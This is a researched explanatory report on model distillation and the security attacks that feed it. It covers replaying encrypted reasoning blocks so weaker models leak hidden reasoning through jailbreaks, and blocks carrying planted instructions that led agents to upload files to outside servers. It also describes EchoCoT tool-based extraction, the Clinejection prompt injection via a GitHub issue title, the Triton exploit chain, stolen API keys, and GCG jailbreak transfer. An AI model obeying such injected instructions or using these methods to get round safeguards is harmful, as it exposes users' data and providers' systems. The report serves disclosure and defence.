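Reinforcement learning also limits what a rival can copy, because the student model has to generate its own attempts and learn from their scores. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains then come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researcher thinks Chinese laboratories could pay human experts for similar starting data, and distil mainly because it is far cheaper. Distillation may therefore save a laboratory time and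 money without producing its models' strongest abilities.

Anthropic, however, found in its own experiments that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distilled model could also become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, because better reasoning carries over between subjects. Anthropic published no figures for these experiments, so they are hard to compare with Lambert's estimate.

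Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a leader is better for catching up than for overtaking, but that a company that has caught up is better placed to pull ahead later. The effect of copying on the race depends on whether it helps laboratories with less computing power much more than those with the most. Distillation probably does, since the leading laboratory has no stronger public model to learn from.

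Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback if providers stopped distillation of their models altogether. Independent labs would suffer most, because large technology companies have data from their own products. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT.

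Measuring the effect of the copied answers directly would require training the same model twice, once with them and once without. Anthropic and the US agencies can count requests, but only the accused laboratories have the data and training methods to make that comparison.

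## How one flaw in reasoning APIs opened four attacks

AI providers hide their models' reasoning traces, so a laboratory that buys Claude's or GPT's answers through fake accounts doesn't normally get them. But until summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sent the traces to API customers in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that a customer could get the provider's own models to reveal them. The same flaw exposed passwords in other people's files and let attackers plant instructions that the victim couldn't read. The providers have since fixed it.

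### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. That text can include failed attempts, intermediate results and details copied from the user's files. Providers hide it because competitors could train on it and because it may contain private or harmful material. Customers usually see only a summary.

The model needs its earlier reasoning again, though, such as when an agent pauses to run a search and then continues with the results. The provider could keep the trace on its servers, but many APIs are stateless. The server keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. This saves storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data.

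The provider therefore encrypts the trace and sends it to the customer as a block of unreadable characters. The customer's software returns the block with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, but the blocks appeared to use a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data. Only someone with the key can read such a block or alter it without the server noticing. The "associated data" is extra information, which could include an account number, that the provider leaves unencrypted but includes in the check for tampering. If the provider doesn't include the account number, an unaltered block passes the check no matter which account sends it.

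Nobody can forge a block like this, but anyone who gets hold of it can use it, like a concert ticket with a hologram but no name.

### Green's replays

The cryptographer Matthew Green noticed the blocks while setting up an AI agent, when Claude's API returned an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. Green then spent a weekend experimenting with them, as described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026). Any change to the encrypted text produced an error, so Green tried sending unaltered blocks to the wrong places.

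OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted old blocks later in the same conversation, in other conversations, and even from other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them in conversations with a different model. Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers.

The server's acceptance of a block didn't prove that the model used its contents, and most replays had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green replayed that block in a session on a different account. The same number appeared in the answer, although it wasn't in the new prompt. When the first session had told the model to withhold a secret, the model usually still withheld it after a replay.

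Green also found that the length of a block can leak a secret. Suppose a company's instructions to a model contain a secret made of ones and zeros, and forbid the model to reveal it. A user asks the model to do a short calculation if the first digit is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. A long block then means the digit is 1. Green tested this on an eight-digit secret, with ten trials per digit. The model's response time gave a similar signal, so a user who could see only a chat window might also be able to learn the secret. Better encryption can't prevent this, because the leak comes from how much the model writes.

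Green reported both problems. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision fine but advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts. Green couldn't say what harm this might prevent.

### Three kinds of compatibility

Panfilov and colleagues tested the blocks of all three providers in early July 2026. They distinguish three ways in which a block can work outside its original place:

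- Cross-session compatibility lets a customer reuse a block in another conversation, or in a different order. It also makes it easy to edit or shorten a long conversation.
- Cross-user compatibility lets one customer use a block from another customer's session. Someone who resumes an agent run that a colleague has shared relies on it.
- Cross-model compatibility lets one model read a block that a different model wrote. It allows a customer to switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task.

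The providers differed most in the third kind.

| Provider | Blocks that other models could read in July 2026 | Weaker model the team used to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of every Claude model tested except Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of earlier models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Those of every Gemini model in the main test | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

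Claude Fable 5 could read the other Claude models' blocks, but only Fable 5 could read its own, so an attacker who wanted its reasoning would have had to get it from Fable 5 directly. The US agencies claim that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot probably didn't get Fable 5's reasoning by replaying blocks to a weaker Claude model, at least not in July, but it could still have trained on Fable 5's answers.

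### Getting a weaker model to copy out the reasoning

The attacker first asks a strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary question. The attacker saves the encrypted block of reasoning that comes back and attaches it to a new request to a weaker model from the same company. The provider's server decrypts the block because it is genuine. The weaker model now has the strong model's reasoning in its input, as if it had written the text itself, and the attacker uses a jailbreak to make it copy the text into its answer.

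Companies train their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, and may add filters that catch a model repeating it. Cheaper models often have weaker protections. Haiku 4.5 revealed the reasoning in response to one fixed prompt, which the team used for every Claude model in its main test. Extracting the reasoning from GPT-5.6 Luna was harder. The team needed different prompts for different blocks, several attempts at each, and ways around safeguards OpenAI had added against distillation.

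The provider's server acts as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It holds a key that the attacker lacks and uses it on whatever block the attacker supplies. Monitoring the strong model for suspicious requests doesn't help, because the only request it receives from the attacker is the original question. If the attacker found the block in someone else's published files, it doesn't receive even that.

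### Checking the copies against the bill

A weaker model might summarise the reasoning instead of copying it, or make some of it up. The team couldn't compare the copies with the originals, but it knew how long the originals were, because providers charge for reasoning tokens and report how many each request used.

The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. They extracted the reasoning, sent it back as input to the model that had written the original, and noted how many tokens the API counted. They then calculated:

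ratio = tokens in the copy ÷ reasoning tokens reported for the original

A complete copy should give a ratio of about 1. In a blog post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report a median of 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the copies were within 5% of the original length. The copies contained roughly five times as much text as the summaries the provider showed to customers.

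Matching lengths are good evidence that the weaker model didn't summarise, but a paraphrase could have the right length by chance. Green's social security number is further evidence because it shows specific content passing from one session to another. The researchers accept that they can't verify every token.

### Reasoning as training data

The most obvious use for the copied reasoning traces is distillation. The traces contain the teacher model's intermediate steps, which a student model would otherwise have to infer from the answers.

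Panfilov and colleagues didn't train another model on the reasoning traces they extracted, but they cite an earlier experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. Those researchers had only GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries, so they trained a second model to reconstruct what the full reasoning might have been. A small open model solved 68.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0% when trained with the reconstructed reasoning. Exact traces might raise the score further, but this experiment can't show by how much.

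*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a more direct comparison that OpenAI ran later. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that extracting 10,000 traces by having Haiku 4.5 copy them out would cost about $720, at 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per trace. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the traces with the strong model, which the attacker avoids by collecting blocks that other people have published.

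The team also used its copies to look for signs that other companies had already trained on Claude's reasoning. The researchers took the first 1% of an Opus 4.8 trace, placed it at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning, and let Kimi continue. They measured how many words and short phrases Kimi's visible answer shared with the start of Opus's answer to the same problem.

They did this for 30 difficult exam questions. The average overlap rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on the 15 in science and mathematics, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on the other 15. The overlap barely changed for Inkling, another open model. Starting Kimi's reasoning with a piece of Inkling's instead of Opus's also made no significant difference, so Kimi wasn't just copying the style of any text it received.

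This fits the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude but doesn't prove it. Training on Claude's ordinary answers, or on Claude's writing that Moonshot had collected from the web, might have produced the same effect. The sample was small, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish records of what their AI agents did, so others can check or repeat the work. These records can include the encrypted reasoning blocks. The developers couldn't read the blocks and had little reason to think anyone else could.

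Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They decoded 315,320 blocks and used a language model to search the text for private information. The search found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 personal details. About 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but each session has many blocks, so 4.9% of the sessions did.

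Many of the personal details in those totals belonged to invented people, because some sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent a fictional customer with a name, passport and payment card. The sessions of real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses and 130 names.

The researchers recovered 704 private items from real users' encrypted reasoning, but 640 of them also appeared in the readable text of the same published sessions. Only the other 64 required decryption, so they are the clearest measure of what the flaw added. Private logs probably contain more secrets than published ones, but an attacker would first have to get hold of them.

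Some of the hidden items may have ended up in the blocks because users asked an agent to clean up a session before they published it. To do this, the model goes back through the conversation and lists in its reasoning what it needs to remove. The visible text then looks clean, but the block contains a list of the secrets. The user can't edit the block, only delete it.

Here the victims had already posted the data publicly, so the attacker only needed a way to read it and didn't have to send them a malicious email or web page. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attacker needed a way to get data out of the victim's system.

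### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but they are more cautious about training the reasoning. If they penalise certain thoughts, a model may learn to stop writing them down, and developers can then no longer use the reasoning to spot bad behaviour. A model may therefore work through a harmful subject in its reasoning and give a harmless answer.

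The team asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal and why, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was about better security, but the decoded reasoning described the weaknesses of particular makes and how thieves exploit them.

This single example is mild, since the weaknesses it mentions are well known. It shows that filtering a model's answers isn't enough if a user can also read its reasoning, but not how often a model would write out something truly dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon.

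### Instructions the victim can't read

An attacker can also put content into a block. The tampering check prevents attackers from forging a block, but they can get a genuine one by asking the provider's model to consider whatever they choose. The check confirms only that one of the provider's models produced the block, not that the model was working for the person who later uses it.

The researchers told o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, to always back up PowerPoint files to an outside server. They saved the model's reasoning block about this instruction and put it into a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. They then asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to that server.

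In a second test, they hid a similar instruction near the end of a long record of an agent doing AI research. When they had Opus 4.7 continue the work, it kept notes in a file and uploaded the file after every change.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, remarks that models seem to treat their own reasoning as "sacrosanct". This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that forged reasoning works better when it imitates the model's style. A replayed block looks even more like the model's own reasoning, because a real model wrote it and the API presents it as reasoning.

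These were demonstrations, without a success rate. A real attack would require the victim to resume a session shared by someone else, and the agent or its script would need a way to send data out. A careful user could also have found the upload command in the PowerPoint script, since only the instruction that led to it was invisible. That invisibility matters most for software that scans conversations for injections, which would have found nothing to flag.

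| Attack | Where the block comes from | Compatibility it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying reasoning for distillation | The attacker's own requests, or published logs | Cross-session and cross-model |
| Reading secrets | Another person's published log | Cross-session and cross-user, usually cross-model |
| Getting harmful detail | The attacker's own requests | Cross-session and cross-model |
| Planting instructions | A block the attacker had a model write | Cross-session and cross-user |

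The demonstrations of planted instructions also moved blocks from one model to another. An attacker could avoid that step by using the victim's model to write the block.

### The campaign in July

Someone was already using replayed blocks before Panfilov and colleagues published their paper in August. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a statement OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that tried to collect the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out as plain text.

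The activity began at a low level on 1 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching the pattern from over 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

At the peak that OpenAI described, each user sent only about four requests in two days. The total of 16,000 requests was far smaller than the millions of exchanges in the distillation campaigns against Claude, but a reasoning trace contains more useful training data than an answer. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts in the experiment that improved a small model's mathematics. OpenAI hasn't published how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded, but if most produced a full trace, those two days would have provided enough data for a similar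 experiment.

The method OpenAI called "novel" was only partly new. Green had told the company in May that its blocks worked across accounts and models. The new part was getting a model to copy out the reasoning reliably, which Green had tried and failed to do. The operators may have learned about the flaw from Green's public post or found it themselves.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but isn't sure that all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Others have also accused Moonshot, but OpenAI's claim is harder to assess than Anthropic's accusations because Anthropic had named the kinds of evidence it relied on.

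### Tying a block to its place

Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, who all acknowledged the report. The attacks then stopped working, and as of August 2026 the results on the 120 programming problems were no longer reproducible. OpenAI also banned the accounts behind the July campaign, tightened its sign-up controls, and shared information about the attack with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

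According to the Snyk blog post, providers largely fixed the flaw by adding session information to each block's tampering check. A block then works only in the conversation it came from and with the model that wrote it.

Tying each block to the user's identity would prevent strangers from decoding blocks in published logs. This would be simple because the server already knows which account is making the request. But it wouldn't stop distillers, who mostly use blocks from their own accounts. To stop them, the provider also has to tie the block to its conversation or its model.

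Tying a block to the exact text of the whole conversation would be the strictest option, but it would break ordinary features. Customers shorten long conversations to save money, start two versions from the same point, and switch models partway through. Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser link, in which each block carries a tag that depends on the one before it:

tagₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(blockₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

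H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of text, and the salts are extra values added before hashing. If someone moves block n+1 to another session, or puts a different block in front of it, the server calculates a different tag and rejects the block.

An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order and ask a compatible model to copy out the reasoning. The attacker would need the whole session instead of one block, which makes large-scale extraction more expensive.

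A provider could avoid the problem by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a random reference number. A leaked log would then contain nothing to decrypt. The provider would pay for storage and have a more complicated API, and customers who want nothing retained would presumably object.

None of these changes protects blocks that people published before the fix, because those blocks contain no information about their user or session. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys, which makes these blocks permanently unreadable but also prevents customers from resuming old sessions. Retiring a key can't undo decoding that has already happened. They also advise users to treat anything private in a shared block as exposed, and to remove reasoning blocks from logs before sharing them.

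### Routes that need no replay

A provider has to decrypt a block for the model to use it, however well the block is protected in transit, which is why the blog post calls encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". A user who can persuade the right model to repeat its reasoning in the right conversation doesn't have to replay a block.

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with tools. Providers usually remove a model's reasoning from its input once it has answered, but they keep it while the model is still using tools, because the model needs it to finish the task. The attacker therefore gives the model a "scratchpad" tool and asks it to save its reasoning there. The model usually saves a polished summary first. The attacker uses the tool to reject this and request a fuller version, repeating the request until the text is long enough.

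The attacker judges each version by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens that the API reports:

length error = | tokens in the copy ÷ tokens reported − 1 |

Some providers also supply a summary, which the attacker can use to check the content. A second language model then improves the wording of the tool's replies over many questions, so that one series of replies works on new questions too.

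Unlike Panfilov's team, Qu and colleagues could compare some of their copies with the originals, because they included three open models whose reasoning anyone can read. They counted a copy as nearly exact if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of tokens matched. On the main set of questions, between 30.8% and 66.4% of attempts met this standard, depending on the model. When they required 99% of tokens to match and a length within 1%, the range was 22.8% to 46.1%.

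They also tested five proprietary models from the Claude and Gemini families. For these, they could check only length and agreement with the summary. In one case, Gemini 3.5 produced 17,645 tokens when the API had reported 18,119, a length error of 2.6%. The first count is approximate because the researchers couldn't use Google's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and had to use a different one.

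The extracted reasoning differs slightly from what the model would have written for an ordinary user, because the model had also received the request to save its notes. Its final answers matched its usual ones 84% to 93% of the time, so its main line of reasoning was probably similar.

The July fix doesn't stop EchoCoT, because the attack gets the same model to repeat its own reasoning within the same conversation. Hiding the token count would remove a way for the attacker to check the copies, but customers need that count to understand their bills. Qu and colleagues also found that removing such signals didn't fully prevent extraction. They reported the attack to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

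In September, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler method in *Capable yet Parsimonious*. They switched off a model's normal reasoning where the API allowed it, then required the model to begin by calling a tool whose only input was text for working through the problem. The model reasoned in that text, which the researchers could read.

The visible reasoning was nearly as effective as the hidden reasoning, although this method doesn't reveal a hidden trace. On 80 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% with no reasoning, 91.3% with the tool and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning customers can't switch off entirely, solved 93.8% with the tool and its reasoning at the lowest setting, compared with 97.5% at a high setting. Reasoning that leads to the right answer may be just as useful to a distiller even if it differs from what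 the model would have written in private.

### OpenAI's November results

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a report on its defences against both kinds of extraction. Attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), these are averages across OpenAI's internal tests.

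The success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief. The tests used six models as attackers.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the replay attacks had stopped working. The 54.0% figure therefore suggests that there were still other ways to recover earlier reasoning after blocks were tied to their conversations, unless OpenAI ran the tests without some of the API's protections.

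OpenAI trained the newer model to resist extraction attempts and added classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. As O'Shei explains, one classifier now scans the text that a model sends to a tool, the route EchoCoT used, before the customer receives it. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, the API also drops the reasoning that came after it, so an attacker can't change the question and then ask about the old reasoning. Because OpenAI introduced these defences together, the overall rates don't show how much each one contributed.

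At the 0.9% success rate in OpenAI's tests, a distiller who made a million attempts would still get about 9,000 traces, close to the number of prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Sending that many requests takes a lot of accounts, and DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

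## How leaked secrets lead to stolen models, and stolen models to better attacks

Some of the resellers who supply distillers with access to models use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a leak at one company can help a rival copy another company's model. A leak can also lead an attacker to a model's weight files. An attacker with a copy of a model can practise jailbreaks and injections on it in private before trying them on the original.

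### From an error message to the weights

Companies that run their own models need software to load the weights, receive requests and return answers. Many use Triton Inference Server, an open-source program from the chip maker NVIDIA. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a chain of flaws that could let an outsider take over a Triton server without logging in. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how the attack works.

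Triton uses components called backends to run models built with different tools. Its Python backend splits the work between two programs, one that handles requests and one that loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region of the computer's memory that both can read and change. Each region has a long, unique name, and the design is safe only if outsiders don't learn that name.

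The chain begins with a very large request that makes the backend exceed its memory limit. The resulting error message includes the full name of the private region, but the name contains no information about the model or its users.

The next step uses a documented feature that lets a customer's program avoid sending large inputs over the network. The program puts the input in its own region of shared memory and gives Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from there and can write the output there too. But Triton didn't check whose region it was, which made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An attacker could give it the leaked name, then use ordinary requests to read and change the backend's private memory.

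The private region also contained pointers, numbers that tell a program where in memory to look, and a queue of messages between the two programs. Wiz says an attacker could run code on the server by changing the pointers so that the backend reads or writes elsewhere in memory, or by putting forged messages in the queue. Wiz withheld further details of this step, so readers can't judge how reliably it works.

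Anyone who controls the server can copy the weights, because the server has to load them to answer requests. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer through an API, but an intruder on the server can copy every layer. Hiding token probabilities or banning suspicious accounts would not prevent this. The intruder could also read users' requests, change the model's answers and attack other machines on the company's network, so a small leak could lead to a stolen model and then to a much larger leak.

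Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. Companies that run Triton had to install the update themselves, whereas Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers.

In the GCVE record, CISA lists exploitation of the flaw that leaked the name as "none" and its technical impact as "partial". The impact rating is reasonable for that flaw alone, but a company that prioritized fixes by such ratings could have delayed the one that breaks the chain.

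### From an issue title to release credentials

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than 5 million installs. Its users report problems by opening "issues" on the project's GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the developers added a Claude-based agent to read and answer each new issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed in *Clinejection* that a stranger could use an issue's title to gain control of Cline's releases.

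Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, which could run commands on the machine that hosted it. The software pasted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper program first. Installing it ran a script from the program's author before the model could inspect the code. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the instruction every time.

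The agent's job on GitHub could read the code and edit issues but couldn't change the code, and the only secret it could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. But it shared a cache with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. A cache stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later jobs can reuse them.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, it deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then save altered files under the same names. GitHub made these deletions only once a day until November 2025, when it began making them immediately, so an attacker could replace the files within minutes.

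At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. That job had credentials for publishing Cline to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute code editor extensions, and to npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. The credentials were meant for test releases but also worked for production releases, because the two extension stores tied each credential to a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

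| Credential | What it allowed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token for the agent's job | Reading code and editing issues | No reported misuse |
| Anthropic API key | Using Claude at Cline's expense | Cline replaced it after the disclosure |
| VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX credentials | Publishing updates to the editor extension | Cline replaced them and found no unauthorised releases |
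| npm credential | Publishing the command-line version of Cline | Someone used it on 17 February 2026 |

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published the details on 9 February. The company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026).

Cline then tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm one. It checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

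Six days later, someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline had told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but this rule covered only Cline's own release process, and anyone with the credential could publish to npm directly.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. An attacker could have used the same credential to publish software that stole passwords.

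It is less certain that the thief got in through the AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the credential. Khan found that nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, Khan's public tool for tampering with caches. This suggests that someone had altered the cache before the disclosure, but it doesn't show how they first got in. Khan considers the agent the most obvious route.

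*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states as fact that the attacker found Khan's demonstration before its publication and used the injection, while the AI Incident Database says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" did so. The attacker certainly misused the credential, and the injection is the most likely explanation for how they got it.

Both kinds of credential could have helped an attacker steal a model, though nobody did in this case. The Anthropic key gave access to Claude, and the npm credential could have let an attacker publish a malicious package that collected AI keys from developers who installed it.

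### Stolen keys and resold access

"LLMjacking" means using someone else's AI account or server without permission. Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, calls it "token jacking" when it involves stolen API keys. Thieves find keys in public code and badly secured file shares, or take them from infected computers. Recently they have also used npm packages that spread by infecting other software their victims build. Published logs are another possible source, since Panfilov's team decoded API keys from reasoning blocks.

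A thief can use a key directly or supply it to a transfer station, the kind of reseller that distillers use. Many of these resellers run on a few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api, which hold a pool of keys, switch between them, send each request to the right model and charge the customer. The customer pays a fraction of the normal price, and the provider bills the key's owner.

Many providers set no limit on usage and bill at the end of a period, so the owner may not notice the charges for some time. In cases Unit 42 investigated, resellers used exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. A thief with access to a developer's whole account, rather than a single key, can also create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

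Transfer stations can generate tens of millions of API calls a day, so a large one could carry a campaign the size of Alibaba's among its other traffic.

Thieves can also take over accounts by stealing cookies, which websites give the browser at login to identify the user on later visits. A program called an infostealer can copy these cookies from an infected computer. Whoever has the copy can enter the account without a password or a second login code, and can probably read its saved conversations.

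Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed stolen data that someone released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included dozens of working API keys, as well as these login cookies:

| Provider | Login cookies | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
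| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The figures for Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover all their services, including email and shopping, so Okta's table doesn't show how many people had logins to an AI product stolen. The Anthropic figure is a better guide. About 7% of the infected machines had an Anthropic login cookie, and 29% of those cookies had not expired. These proportions come from a single collection of stolen data, so they don't show how common such theft is overall.

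Some criminals look for AI servers that need no key. In a campaign that the security company Pillar Security named *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, attackers searched the internet for companies' own model servers that accepted requests without a login. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that the attackers resold access to these servers, stole data and tried to reach other systems inside the companies. They also looked for servers that connect models to outside tools.

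Sysdig, a security company that tracks this kind of theft, considers the operation the first with a clear marketplace and identifiable operators. An open server like this lets outsiders get answers from the model, but they would need another weakness, such as the Triton flaws, to copy its weights.

Stolen access leads to a copied model when a distiller buys enough answers through it to train a model on. Unit 42 says states can use transfer stations to train their own models, but it doesn't describe a case. Anthropic provides better evidence, reporting that the resellers behind distillation campaigns used stolen keys, but it doesn't say what share of the copied answers came through those keys.

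### Practising on a copy

An attacker who tests jailbreaks on a commercial service leaves a record of every failure and may lose the account. With a local copy, the attacker can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and the provider sees none of them. The attacker then sends the original model only the prompts that worked on the copy. Researchers say an attack "transfers" if it also works on the other model.

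Someone with the model's weight files has an identical copy. It should respond as the original does, apart from random variation and any filters or hidden prompts the provider adds. A distilled copy or a related model is only similar, so an attack that works on it may fail on the original.

Local weights also allow more systematic searches. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens s to a request x and looks for the string that makes a chosen reply y most likely:

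s* = argmaxₛ p(y | x, s)

The reply y is usually the start of a cooperative answer. GCG uses the model's weights to estimate which token changes would raise the probability of y, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. An API customer can't compute these estimates without the weights.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes jailbreaks carry over. They gave 20 open models the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then compared the two models' lists:

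similarity = links in both models' lists ÷ links in either model's list

If two models' lists each have 100 entries and share 50 of them for every prompt, the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. No pair with high similarity had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer.

The researchers then used distillation to make models more alike, training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In the largest of three such tests, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks designed on the student worked better on the teacher after the training than before.

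A distiller who asks only about coding or mathematics may therefore also end up with a better model for testing attacks. A provider that looks only for harmful requests would miss this preparation. But Angell and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for Claude or GPT.

They also had to keep the student from losing its own safety training, so they mixed in 5,120 refusals it had written earlier. In the 2025 study *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, a copied medical model kept none of the original's safety limits, and one automated jailbreak method succeeded on it in all 100 cases. A copy like this is dangerous in itself but poor for testing attacks, because an attack that works on it may still fail on the original.

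Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open model, so attackers can practise on the original. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models and five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks tuned on an original model with GCG, an automated attack method, worked on its fine-tuned versions an average of 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the original model.

The researchers' method raised this to between 63% and 89%. The attacker fine-tunes several versions of the open model and notes which jailbreaks also work on them. The attacker then trains simple classifiers to identify those jailbreaks from the original model's internal activity, and searches for new prompts that the classifiers rate highly. The attacker never has to send a test prompt to the company's product.

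Further training with human feedback reduced the success rate but didn't remove the problem. For the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-7B, the rate fell from 83% to 70%. The paper's title refers to leaked models, but the developers of the models tested had published the weights. These models were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial models.

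### Where transfer works and where it fails

Four papers from 2026 tested whether attacks transfer to commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to tune injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried them on agents that ran other models. The test included only tasks where the injections had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once.

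*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) measured attacks on an agent's stored memory. Researchers had tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and then used them on GPT-5. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven jailbreak methods that had succeeded on Qwen3-8B.

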